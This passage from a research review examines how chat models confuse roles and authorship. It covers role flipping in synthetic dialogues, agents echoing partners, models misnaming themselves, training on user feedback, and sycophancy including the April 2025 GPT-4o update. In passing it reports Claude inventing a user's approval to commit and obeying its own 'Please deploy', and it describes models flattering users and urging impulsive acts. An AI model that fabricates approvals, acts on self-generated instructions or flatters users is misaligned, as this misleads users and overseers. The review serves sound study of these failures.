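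The two studies also measured different things. An internal score close to the assistant's need not determine what the model answers when asked directly who wrote a text, especially after it has reasoned. A simple experiment could settle this for gpt-oss-20b by putting assistant-style, user-style and neutral text in each slot and asking the model who wrote it. If the model never attributes assistant-style text in the user's slot to itself, it can use the tag to answer this question even when the probe's score follows style. If it often does, it recognises its own messages by slot only when style is uninformative, which is rare in real conversations.

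### What training on its own logs should do

A model may learn little new from ordinary logs about recognising its own messages by their slot in the template. The tags in these logs are correct, but the next reply seldom depends on who wrote an earlier message. Logs of agents should help more, because an agent has to distinguish what it has done from what a user or a tool has reported. Whether an earlier version of the model wrote the replies doesn't matter for this purpose, as long as the template is the same.

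By weights, the age of the log matters. If a model trains on unfiltered replies that it has just sampled, the average update is zero:

E[∇_θ log p_θ(x)] = 0, for x sampled from p_θ

This holds because the probabilities always sum to one, so the model can't raise all of them at once. Real logs change the model because developers select some replies over others, products sample at other temperatures, or an earlier version wrote the replies. In the last case, training makes the old replies more likely under the new weights. The new model's predictions on them should then have lower entropy, more like its predictions on its own text. This should make it harder for the model to tell its own text from its predecessor's.

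If a model recognises its earlier messages by their style, training on logged conversations will probably broaden or narrow the range of styles that sound familiar to it. Several years of conversations from different versions would broaden that range. Logs from a single version with one consistent voice would make the model more confident about that voice, and perhaps quicker to deny having written an earlier message in a different one, such as a pirate's.

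An easy first test would be to have all four OLMo-3 32B checkpoints read one another's replies in all three formats, and to run the neutral descriptions from Li and colleagues through each checkpoint. This would show how a later checkpoint reads an earlier one's text, whether the widening gap after reinforcement learning is more than increased predictability, and at which stage the mark for the assistant's slot appears.

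To isolate the effect of logs, the researcher would then need to train two copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts, one with replies from an earlier version and the other with replies from an unrelated model. The researcher would run both copies and the original checkpoint on new replies from all the models involved, using the same template throughout. If the account by weights is right, the copy trained on the earlier version's replies should lose most of the entropy gap between its own text and that version's, while the other copy should keep more of it. The mark for the assistant's slot should change by about the same amount in both copies, because their training data would have the same tags.

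## Training on dialogues that other models wrote

Developers often train a chat model on replies that a different model wrote. Some replies come from synthetic dialogues, in which one model writes both the user's and the assistant's messages. Others come from borrowed logs, in which another developer's model answered messages from a person or a program.

In a synthetic dialogue, the simulated user may start talking like the assistant, so the user tag no longer matches the text. In logs of people talking to another model, the speakers usually stay distinct, but the assistant may introduce itself as ChatGPT.

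### How a model holds both sides of a conversation

A chat model normally writes only under the assistant tag. To make a synthetic dialogue, a developer can run two copies of the model and give each its own system prompt, one describing the user and the other the assistant. Each copy writes its own messages under the assistant tag and reads the other's under the user tag. When saving the dialogue as training data, the developer changes the tag on the simulated user's messages from assistant to user.

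A single model can also play both the customer and the assistant. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) fine-tuned models of up to about a billion parameters on separate samples for the customer's turns and the assistant's, masking the other side's turns in each. To generate a new dialogue, the software swaps the system prompt before every turn so that the model alternates between the two roles.

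*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) presented one of the first large collections of dialogues written by language models. It paired each of 50 user occupations with each of 50 assistant occupations and used 10 tasks per pair, which gave 25,000 conversations between two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The copy playing the user had to begin its messages with "Instruction:", and the copy playing the assistant had to begin with "Solution:" and end with "Next request."

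The copies didn't always keep to these roles. Sometimes the assistant began giving instructions and the user carried them out, which Li, Hammoud and colleagues called role flipping. They added "Never flip roles!" to both system prompts, and their software ended a conversation if the assistant gave an instruction. The copies could also get stuck thanking each other or saying goodbye, so the user could use a special token to end the conversation.

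### How often the roles flipped

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, searched the CAMEL conversations for messages with the wrong label, such as a user's message that began with "Solution:". They found these messages, or flips, in 2.94% of conversations. Flips were rare in the first six messages, and conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole collection. The rate differed about tenfold between some of the user's occupations, and conversation length did not explain the difference.

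In one conversation, one copy played an accountant giving instructions to an actor, played by the other. After six messages, the accountant apologised for an error that hadn't happened and asked the actor to repeat the last instruction, which the actor did. The accountant then wrote "Solution:" and repeated, almost word for word, what the actor had said earlier about entering expenses. The actor replied, "Next request, please."

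The accountant's apology is what Das and colleagues call an interruption, a message with neither label. Interruptions occurred in 26.12% of conversations, and 8.22% of those conversations also had a flip. The flip rate in conversations without an interruption works out to only about 1.1%. In 88.8% of conversations with both, the interruption came first. Das and colleagues suggest that confusion triggers the flip, which fits the accountant's case. However, longer conversations also have more chances for both.

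The search found role flips only in the user's messages, although Li, Hammoud and colleagues had written that the assistant usually started them. The rule that ended a conversation when the assistant gave an instruction may have removed most of the assistant's flips. The search would also have missed a user who gave advice under the label "Instruction:", so the true rate is probably higher than 2.94%.

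### Echoing in negotiations between agents

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce studied a looser form of the same problem in *Echoing*. They had pairs of AI agents, one as customer and one as seller, negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. An agent was echoing if it dropped its assigned role and adopted its partner's language or aims. In one hotel negotiation, the customer's agent proposed a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

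They ran more than 2,500 conversations in 66 configurations and had GPT-4o judge the ones that ended in a deal. Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 60% on all three tasks, while GPT-5 never exceeded 10%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

Reasoning before each reply made little difference. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and the others in 37.7%, and the rate barely changed with the amount of reasoning. Telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue didn't stop the echoing either. Echoing usually began late, at turn 7.6 on average, and most negotiations ended within ten turns.

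The best remedy was a structured response, in which the agent states its role in one field and writes its message in another. This puts a reminder of the role next to the new text, however long the conversation gets. Echoing then fell to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The real drop is smaller than the difference between 32.8% and 9%, because the 32.8% average includes Gemini models, which the team did not test with structured responses.

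Some of the remaining 9% may be errors by the judge, GPT-4o, which agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations. If it wrongly flagged 9% of echo-free conversations, the measured echoing rate would be 9% even if no echoing occurred.

A follow-up, *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), gives this doubt some support. It paired a client who wanted help with a responder who talked it over, and tried two ways of showing the client the conversation so far. One was the ordinary transcript with standard role labels. The other relabelled the transcript for each agent, marking its own messages as "self" and the other agent's as "partner".

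With relabelling, human annotators found no echoing, but a judge model still flagged it in 3% to 24% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. The table shows how often the annotators found echoing with the ordinary transcript, in a sample of 50 conversations for each pair.

| Model playing the client | GPT-4o-mini as responder | DeepSeek-V3.2 as responder | Qwen-Plus as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
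| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

In one of these conversations, the client began by saying that financial planning was overwhelming. Two messages later it asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" By the end the client was telling the responder "You've got this", and the responder was thanking the client for the support.

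Models did not consistently echo more often when paired with themselves than with another model. Qwen-Plus echoed in 19% of conversations with itself and 33% with DeepSeek, but samples of 50 are too small to draw much from that difference. The clearest pattern is that GPT-4o-mini did poorly as the client whichever model it was paired with.

### Why the voices converge

Luo and Laban propose three causes. First, the role labels may be ambiguous. If both agents read the same transcript, the client can see its own earlier messages under the user tag and the responder's under the assistant tag. When the client then writes in the assistant's slot, the responder's messages look like the ones it should continue. Second, chat training may pull any model towards giving advice and support, whatever role it is playing. Third, each agent's slips become part of the other's input, so a small slip can grow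 over several turns.

Relabelling removed the echoing that human annotators could see, which is strong evidence that labels mattered in that experiment. But labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because many agents in the Salesforce negotiations echoed even though each kept its own version of the conversation and received only its partner's messages.

Chat training explains why models confuse roles mostly on one side of the conversation, when they play the part less like an assistant's. The model playing the user switched roles in the CAMEL conversations, and models playing customers echoed their partners more than models playing sellers did. The assistants that Naous and colleagues merely told to act as users had the same weakness.

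Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the user's role in a model's internal activity. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on real dialogues twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They then calculated the average difference

v = (1/N) Σ_d [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

where h(d, r) is the activity in one layer as the model starts to reflect on dialogue d from the viewpoint of role r, and N is the number of dialogues. Both reflections concern the same dialogue, so subtracting one from the other should cancel the topic and leave the role.

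Adding v to the model's activity made its writing more like a user's. When the unaltered model had to request help with flat-pack furniture, it asked the assistant to review the manual, organize the parts and guide it through each step. The altered model wrote "Hi, I need help" and named the problem. A judge rated how much such requests sounded like a user's on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.51 to 3.76. Most of the 20 assistant traits that Jeong and colleagues tested, such as being cooperative or accommodating, pointed modestly away from v.

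They then had the unaltered model play the user in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. Its activity along v declined over the course of the conversations with each of four descriptions of the user. The assistant's messages came from existing logs and did not react to the simulated user, so reading the accumulating assistant messages, or the model's own imitation of a user, was enough to cause the decline without a feedback loop between two agents.

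Artificially strengthening the user's role does not yet work well. In maths lessons, real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages, while the simulated student did so in 39.4% without the added direction and 57.2% when it was added strongly. More conventional precautions also have limits. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents still often behaved inconsistently, even though both were reminded of their roles at every step and a message was regenerated when an agent forgot its role.

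### From a faulty dialogue to a faulty model

These experiments found faults in dialogues, but a model trained on the dialogues won't necessarily pick up those faults. Li, Hammoud and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the CAMEL conversations, then had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's on 20 tasks like those in the conversations. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model on 14 of the tasks, but nobody checked whether that model had learned to flip roles.

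Das and colleagues trained models on several other kinds of synthetic data but not on simulated conversations. In one test they corrupted half of the examples in a set of human-written instructions and answers, and the resulting model performed worse. This is weak evidence about role flipping, because the model was learning to write the corrupted answers, whereas the flips in CAMEL were in the user's messages, which training usually excludes from the loss.

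Even without a mask, the flips are rare. About 735 of the 25,000 conversations (2.94%) contain one. The conversations average 14.4 messages, half of them from the user, so the collection has about 180,000 user messages. If each affected conversation has one flipped message, one user message in 245 is flipped, and a model that learned to predict the collection perfectly would write the assistant's part under the user tag about 0.4% of the time.

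With the usual mask, the reply after the flip matters more than the flip itself. After the accountant copied the actor's solution, the actor answered "Next request, please", as if it had just given the solution itself. Training on that reply trains a model to make a self-attribution error by treating an assistant's words under the user tag as its own. If the actor had pointed out that the accountant was repeating an old message, the same flip would have helped train the model to follow the tag.

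It would be more dangerous if the assistant switched roles and gave an instruction, because the usual loss mask would train the model to write instructions in the assistant's turns. A model that learned this could write something like the "Please deploy" that Claude mistook for Dwyer's instruction, though there is no evidence that Claude learned it from synthetic dialogues. CAMEL's rule of ending a conversation when the assistant gave an instruction was therefore a sensible precaution, even if Li, Hammoud and colleagues introduced it for other reasons.

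Suh and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They used reinforcement learning to train assistants in conversations with simulated users, and varied only the simulated user. In one version, it was an ordinary chat model prompted to act as a user. In another, it was the same chat model after training on real users' messages. The team then had 283 people compare the assistants while working on a piece of writing.

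People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing chat model to the original assistant 50.6% of the time, so the training had essentially no benefit. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time. The first assistant had appeared to improve greatly in conversations with its own training partner, from 68.5 to 88.5 on a 100-point scale, but it had learned to do well with a user unlike the people it later talked with.

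This is good evidence that an unrealistic user can harm an assistant that is never trained to write the user's words. But Suh and colleagues measured which replies people preferred, and an assistant can write dull replies without confusing its role with the user's. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on role-flipped dialogues and then counts how often it flips roles, so whether role confusion carries over in the same way is still unknown.

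A researcher could settle much of this by training three copies of a small model on CAMEL conversations, all with the usual loss mask. The first copy would train on clean conversations, the second on conversations with role flips in the user's messages, and the third on conversations with role flips in the assistant's messages. If only the third copy later gave orders in the assistant's slot, the mask would offer real protection against a simulated user that slips out of its role. The researcher should also show each copy its own replies under the user tag, since the second copy might have learned to treat them as messages it had just sent.

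### How a model learns another model's name

A fault in a trained model is easier to trace to its training logs when another model wrote the replies in them. ShareGPT, for example, consists largely of people's conversations with ChatGPT. When a user in one of these conversations asks "Who are you?", the reply may be "I'm ChatGPT". The usual loss mask keeps the assistant's replies as training targets, so the new model is trained to say that it is ChatGPT.

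A few such replies can have a large effect because few other training examples answer the same question. Suppose a developer trains a model on 500,000 conversations that another model wrote, and the assistant calls itself ChatGPT in 300 of them. The developer adds 100 examples that give the new model's real name. If the questions are worded alike, the model that best fits the data will answer "ChatGPT" 300 / (300 + 100), or 75%, of the time. The other 499,700 conversations have little effect on this rate because nobody in them asks for the assistant's name.

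Developers can easily correct this fault. By the same arithmetic, the rate would fall to 10% with 2,700 examples of the right name. Developers can also filter out replies that contain the wrong name. But if all the correct examples are in English, a user who asks in Chinese may still get the wrong name.

A model learns its name from training or a system prompt, because it can't work it out by examining its own weights. Text written before the model's release may not mention it. In tests for *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), the older models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to have no clear idea which model they were. Four reasoning models gave the right family name, such as "Claude" or "Gemini", in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. Reasoning may help a model recall what it has learned about itself, but it doesn't provide new evidence about which weights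 are running.

### Other ways to get the wrong name

A model may misidentify itself even if its developer didn't train it on the output of another company's model. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. Because the models' outputs differed substantially, the researchers concluded that the cause was hallucination rather than copying.

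The comparison is good evidence that these models were not ChatGPT under another label, but much weaker evidence that the developers hadn't trained on ChatGPT's replies. The 300 replies in the example above were enough to teach the name, and they would leave most of a model's answers unchanged. Calling the error a "hallucination" also doesn't explain why the model gave that particular name.

Web text is one plausible source of a model's mistaken claims about its identity. When a reply from Spark, a model made by the Chinese company iFlytek, named OpenAI as its developer and linked to OpenAI's developer site, iFlytek blamed common training data that contained such links. A model trained on thousands of pages about ChatGPT may learn that an AI assistant is usually called ChatGPT. Li, Zhuang and colleagues also describe Chinese-language replies from Google's Gemini-Pro that identified it as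 Baidu's model Wenxin. Google seems unlikely to have deliberately trained Gemini on output from Baidu's model, and Chinese web text would explain why the error depended on the language.

The web also contains many conversations people have copied from chatbots. A developer who collects web pages can therefore train on another model's replies without meaning to. This makes it harder to tell whether a model learned something from text about ChatGPT or from text that ChatGPT wrote.

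A model can also pick up an old name from its own developer's earlier models. Li, Zhuang and colleagues mention GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3. It could have learned that name from web pages written before GPT-4 existed or from the older model's replies. A company that trains version 3 of its assistant on version 2's logs could easily end up with a version 3 that calls itself version 2.

A model that gives a different name from the one it is sold under is sometimes correct. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a poet". Forty answers identified the exact model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Parikh then checked 96 services that offered open models through the marketplace OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One service sold Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick. The model correctly called itself Gemma 4, but a user would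 have thought it was confused.

The developer a model falsely names is weak evidence of why it makes the mistake. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. Krishna and Jain found that most of the false claims in their tests named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Other developers have the most reason to copy these companies' models, but people also write about these companies the most, so a model could learn the names from copied dialogues or from human writing.

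The form of Kimi K2.5's reply, which greeted the user as Claude, is a slightly better clue. An article about Claude would teach a model facts about Claude, but a conversation with Claude would also teach it to greet users as Claude. Some kind of dialogue with Claude is therefore the more likely source, though that dialogue could have reached the training data through a web page.

Parikh's method might help to separate these cases. A model that trained on millions of replies from the model it claims to be might tend to choose the same poets and sounds, while one that learned only the name from web text should have no special tendency to do so. A researcher would first have to train models on known amounts of borrowed text to see how much of it changes such answers.

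### The wrong name in the right slot

Kimi could call itself Claude without confusing its own messages with the user's, because a model learns names and roles from different features of the training data. It learns a name from the few replies in a borrowed log that mention one, and learns turn-taking and role boundaries from the tags and end-of-turn tokens in every message. If the new developer formats the log properly, a conversation with the wrong name in it teaches the model who speaks when as well as any other. The flipped CAMEL conversations teach this badly, even though they may contain no model's name at all.

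Training on another model's dialogues could still affect how a model recognises its own writing, since it makes the other model's style more familiar. A developer could correct every name in the logs and leave that style intact. The new model might then give its own name reliably but claim to have written text that came from the other model.

A model that gets its own name wrong can mistake another speaker's role for its own when names are the only labels for the speakers. Suppose several agents work in one conversation, and the harness puts all their messages under the user tag with headings such as "Claude:" and "Kimi:". If Kimi identifies itself as Claude, it may treat Claude's promises as its own and ignore instructions addressed to Kimi. A harness can avoid this by stating each agent's name in its system prompt and putting that agent's messages under the assistant tag.

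## Learning from how users reply

A model trained to imitate logged replies learns the bad ones along with the good. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on replies that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had given to real users. Qwen's win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The older models were weaker than Qwen at many such tasks, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

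That dissatisfaction may be more useful than the replies, because a user's next message often shows whether the last answer was good. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat. About 26.5% repeated an earlier request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% were repeated requests with feedback.

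Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from users' replies. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judge models that usually score such experiments. They had Gemini 3 Flash revise 1,000 logged model responses with and without the user's feedback. The revisions resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without. When only the revision with feedback resolved it, a stronger Gemini model acting as judge chose that revision just 34% of the time.

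In these real conversations, "resolved" meant that the revision did what the feedback asked, so obeying a mistaken user would have counted as a success. Feedback also helped when Don-Yehiya and colleagues had inserted the errors themselves, so obedience can't explain the whole benefit. But they found that only 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for one may not be vegan.

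### The self-feeding chatbot

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot for small talk that collected training examples from its own conversations. A classifier estimated from each user message how satisfied the user was. If the user seemed satisfied, the chatbot learned to produce that message as its own next line. Otherwise it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" It learned to predict the user's answer as a separate task, marked by a special token.

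They tested whether the chatbot could pick the right reply out of 20. When trained on 20,000 examples from conversations between people, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised accuracy to 39.7%. Adding the chatbot's own replies as targets instead lowered accuracy to 19.3%, or to 22.7% when a classifier kept only the replies that seemed to have satisfied the user.

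Hancock and colleagues' chatbot learned to speak by copying its users. This worked because both people in small talk play the same role, and Hancock and colleagues doubted that it would work where the roles differ. With an assistant's logs, copying the user would train the model to write requests like "Make it shorter" where the assistant's reply should go. More recent methods avoid this by using the user's words only to judge or revise the assistant's reply.

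### Scoring a reply in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. It divides a log into triples (x, y, o), one for each assistant reply followed by a user message, where x is the whole conversation before the reply, y is the reply and o is the user's next message.

The model processes each reply twice. The first time it sees only x, as it would in ordinary use. The second time, the request in x also contains the user's next message, labelled as a future message, with the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt". The reply y stays in the assistant's slot both times. The model doesn't write a new answer but calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the old one. The training signal for token i is

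A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

where π is the model's probability and y_<i stands for the earlier tokens of the reply. If the follow-up makes a token less likely, A_i is negative and training lowers the token's probability. If the follow-up makes it more likely, training raises it.

The full loss compares the two sets of predictions over the whole vocabulary:

L(θ) = Σᵢ KL(π_θ(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄_θ(· | x, o, y_<i))

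KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σᵥ pᵥ log(pᵥ / qᵥ) for two distributions p and q, and it is zero only when they are identical. The bar over the second π means that training treats the hindsight predictions as fixed, so the ordinary predictions move towards the hindsight ones, which come from the same model. When the model wrote the reply, weighting each token's update by A_i gives the same result on average, and the team used this simpler version.

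In live use, the model would answer, wait for the user's next message, update its weights and continue. Old logs contain replies written by other models. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same loss to those replies anyway and accept that the update is biased, since the model in training might never have written them.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "YES" or "NO". The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The words after "YES" get negative scores. In another example, the user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is. Because the second message is unrelated to the email, the scores are close to zero throughout, so the developer doesn't have to remove unrelated messages first.

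### A right correction and a wrong one

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Sydney" and the user replies "No, it's Canberra". The model originally gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, "Canberra" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. When the correction is added to its context, these probabilities become 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05.

The signal for "Sydney" is log(0.05 / 0.6), or about −2.48, so training makes that answer less likely. Most of the lost probability should go to "Canberra", which was already the main alternative. The next user who asks is more likely to get the right answer, even though the model was never trained to copy "Canberra" from the user's message.

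Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia and correctly answers "Canberra", with a probability of 0.9, but the user insists on Sydney. If the user's message lowers the probability of "Canberra" to 0.45, the signal is log(0.45 / 0.9), or −0.69, and training weakens the right answer. If the probability stays at 0.9, the signal is zero and the user's mistake doesn't affect the model.

SDPO has no check on whether the user is right other than the model's own reaction to the user. So the more readily a model defers to users in conversation, the more false claims it will learn from its logs. SDPO also treats complaints about format and complaints about facts alike, although users have the final say only on format. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish benign feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

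User messages invented by the model would also be a problem for SDPO. When Claude answered its own question with "Yes, go ahead and commit! Great progress", no user had approved anything. If a log stored that line under the user tag, SDPO would treat it as a satisfied user's reply.

### Results on WildChat

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 50,000 triples from about 14,000 conversations in WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for user messages that contain feedback. They also trained one model on a random WildChat sample of the same size. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, IFEval (which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions), the maths and coding prompts of Arena-Hard v2, and MMLU-Pro (a knowledge test).

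| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Imitating the logged replies | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |
| SDPO on WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| SDPO on WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| SDPO on random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |

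On all four tests, imitation harmed the 4B model far more than SDPO helped it. SDPO's largest gain was 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, where imitation lowered the same model's score by 19 points. The team had also tuned the learning rate on the 4B model. Two 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models improved by only about one point on AlpacaEval. The random sample still helped a little on two tests, so the method seems fairly robust to uninformative messages.

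Training on users' replies can also adapt a model quickly to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model's style soon reversed too. This flexibility is helpful for style, but a user with firm false beliefs could presumably exploit it.

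### Deciding which feedback to trust

Other methods filter the user's feedback before it affects the model's weights. In one of the two methods that Jin and colleagues developed at Meta, Llama 3.1 8B rewrites a reply using the user's feedback. A reward model scores both versions, taking into account a summary of the user's past preferences, and the developer discards any rewrite that scores lower than the original. Preference training then favours the remaining rewrites over the originals.

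The trained model beat ChatGPT's original replies in 52.0% of comparisons, up from 32.5% before training. But a version that wrote new replies without seeing the feedback reached 46.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on what users had said. Without the filter, the gain on this kind of test shrank to 2.5 points.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the team had also replaced the assistant's messages in the logs with Llama's. The users' complaints were therefore about replies that the training data no longer contained. For example, a user's request to ChatGPT for more statistics might now follow a Llama reply that was already full of them. This mismatch could explain some of the noise that made filtering so important.

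Their second method needs no follow-up message. The model writes 64 candidate replies to a request, the reward model scores them against the summary of the user's preferences, and training favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one. The method therefore uses earlier messages to judge replies the user never commented on.

In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), the model first turns each user's feedback into explicit rules. If a user complains that a news report on a scientific paper is too technical, one rule might be to use plain language. The model then revises its reply to fit the rules, and the original and revised replies form a preference pair. It also tries to predict the rules from the request alone, and a second model measures how far the prediction is from what the user wanted.

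If the gap is small for a group of similar requests, the method trains an adapter (an add-on to the model) to write better answers directly. If the gap is large, the feedback could be valuable new knowledge or nonsense, and the model can't distinguish the two. In that case, the method trains a separate adapter to criticise drafts as a user might, and the original model revises its draft in response. This keeps the user's perspective in separate weights and a separate step, so it doesn't change how the assistant writes its first answer.

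On requests with short inputs and long outputs, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 74.43 to 77.09, whereas ordinary preference training on the same pairs lowered it to 70.39. The feedback in that test came from a simulated user. The filter is also biased, because it gives the most weight to feedback the model could have predicted. This helps protect against false claims, but it discounts a surprising true correction as much as a surprising false one.

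### Whom a model believes

All these methods depend to some extent on how readily a model accepts what users tell it. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, measured this in 2,988 artificial conversations where neither speaker had better evidence. In one, the user says that the chair is green and the assistant says that it is yellow. They then disagree about a plate, and the user asks for the colour of the chair. Other conversations use letters and numbers instead of objects and colours. Each speaker has the last word on the queried item equally often, so a preference for recent statements doesn't affect the result. The score is

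(N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant)

where N_user counts the answers that match the user's claim and N_assistant those that match the assistant's. A score of 1 means that the model always sides with the user, and −1 that it always sides with the assistant. The team tested 26 commercial and 26 open models. The scores below follow from the shares of answers they reported.

| Model | Numbers | Colours |
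|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | −0.12 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.03 | −0.12 |

Most of the open chat models clearly favoured the user, while base models and reasoning models were closer to neutral. Pan and colleagues describe GPT-5 as having little or no bias, based on its average score, but it strongly favoured the user on colours. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are more useful for comparing kinds of training than for judging current products.

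To find out which training causes the bias, the team further trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Preference training on two common datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, made both models favour the user more. Supervised fine-tuning on three sets of worked solutions to reasoning problems made them favour the user less. A dataset designed to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users even when they are wrong, had only a slight effect.

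The preference data was used with a preference algorithm and the reasoning data with supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison can't show whether the data or the algorithm mattered more. The team also showed that a few hundred steps of preference training on their own artificial conversations could push a model in either direction. The change carried over to debates about philosophy and public policy, with little effect on tests of maths, knowledge and following instructions.

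Reasoning models may be neutral because they ignore who is speaking. Of 100 reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, 88 either treated the latest statement as the current one or fell back on that rule after looking for a hidden pattern. Only two explicitly favoured a speaker. Reasoning protects models from some kinds of user pressure more reliably than others. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that written reasoning consistently made models less likely to choose a wrong answer because the user liked it, but that when the user only asked "Are you sure?", reasoning helped some models and barely affected others.

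### Preference training is only part of the cause

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models for sycophancy after each stage of training, using three measures. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and measure, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training.

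Preference data can increase deference without being its main source in a released model, so this result and those from Pan and colleagues can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. The two teams also measured different things. Agreeing with a user's politics involves flattery and prior opinions, which play little part in a dispute over an imaginary chair.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce the problem either. OLMo 3 7B agreed with users' stated opinions 79.6% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 81.8% after preference training, and 93.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Training on reasoning may make a model defer less to users about chairs and numbers but agree with them more about politics.

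### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27 the company could see the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

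The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

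For example, suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.6 on ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings have 10% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.96 to 0.72. If they have 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.82 to 0.76.

OpenAI's checks had the same weakness as the reward. Small-scale user tests looked good because users liked the model, and no pre-release test measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results.

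This evidence concerns ratings rather than learning from written replies. A follow-up message can reward agreement in general, as a thumbs-up can, but it can also supply a specific false claim, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The episode also doesn't explain GPT-4o's high score in the chair test, because Pan and colleagues tested that model on April 30, after the rollback.

### Is sycophancy a role failure?

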